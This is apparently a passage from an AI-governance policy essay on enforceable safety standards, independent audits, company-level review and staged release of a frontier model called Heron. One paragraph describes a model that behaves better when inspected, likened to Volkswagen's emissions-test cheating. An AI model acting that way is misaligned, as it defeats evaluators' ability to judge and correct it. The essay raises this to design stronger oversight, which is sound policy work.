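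This is a good precedent for separating the people who write standards from the companies that pay for them, but a weaker one for doing without government. A government agency forced the club to reform, regulators can still block its appointments, and companies follow the standards because the law requires it.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that AI standards should be enforceable. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) sets out his view that companies should write standards with governments and civil society, and that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion." He points to the Financial Action Task Force, which writes rules against money laundering. Countries that ignore them can end up on a blacklist that cuts them off from much of the financial system. In Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally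 binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler also objects that the White House Accord lets companies define their own oversight. He does not want officials to write every rule. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, which he co-wrote in 2024, asks government to act "less as a dictator of practices and more of an overseer."

Wilf-Townsend tries to combine independence with enforcement. Private auditors would do the routine testing under long contracts, so that nobody could dismiss them at short notice, and a federal agency would supervise them. He concedes that auditors have serious conflicts of interest, as the Gujarat experiment and the credit rating agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis showed. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* proposes a similar split, in which private organisations measure the risks and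 the government decides what to force companies to do. The private organisations would lose their accreditation if they stopped being independent. But a president who controls the official granting accreditation could favour lenient auditors.

States can reduce this dependence on the federal government. In July, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The president could not cancel an Illinois audit by dismissing a federal official, although the audit alone would not be enough to keep Heron off the market.

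### Why medicines and aircraft are an imperfect guide

Supporters of company boards can fairly use Carpenter and Ezell's point that a model, unlike a pill, keeps changing after approval. One answer is to review the company instead of each model. Inspectors would examine how it tests changes, who can approve them and what happens when a safeguard fails. In August, the Cato Institute (2026) described a version in which accredited evaluators would test frontier models before deployment, monitor them afterwards and audit the company's practices. Reviewing only the company would not be enough, because careful people following good procedures can still build a dangerous model.

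Danger is also harder to measure in a model than in an aircraft. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and measure the force, but Heron's reviewers have to rely on substitutes such as the number of attacks that get past a filter. They can allow a wide margin for error and treat a model as dangerous when they can't rule out the danger, as OpenAI did with Astra. A board would have to do the same, but it would have a commercial reason to keep the margin small.

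Unlike a wing, a model might behave better when it is being inspected. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers installed that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave well in tests without anyone intending it. As with the cars, reviewers need to look beyond tests, at records of what Heron does in ordinary use, including use by the company's own staff.

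Those records matter even more because harm can begin long before release. According to Lehane, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider internal use. Testing then is better than waiting until the release decision, but OpenAI runs the test and can change it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployments.

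Staged release could shorten the wait for outside approval. In April, Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and gave it to a small group of cyberdefence partners. It widened access in July, after the federal government agreed, as Gadinis notes. Heron's developer could start with 50 vetted laboratories on 1 June while auditors tested the filter and read the logs. This would reveal accidents and odd behaviour better than misuse, because vetted scientists are unlikely to attack the filter the way a terrorist would. Somebody would also have to decide when to move to the next stage, and the company's sales team would want that to happen soon.
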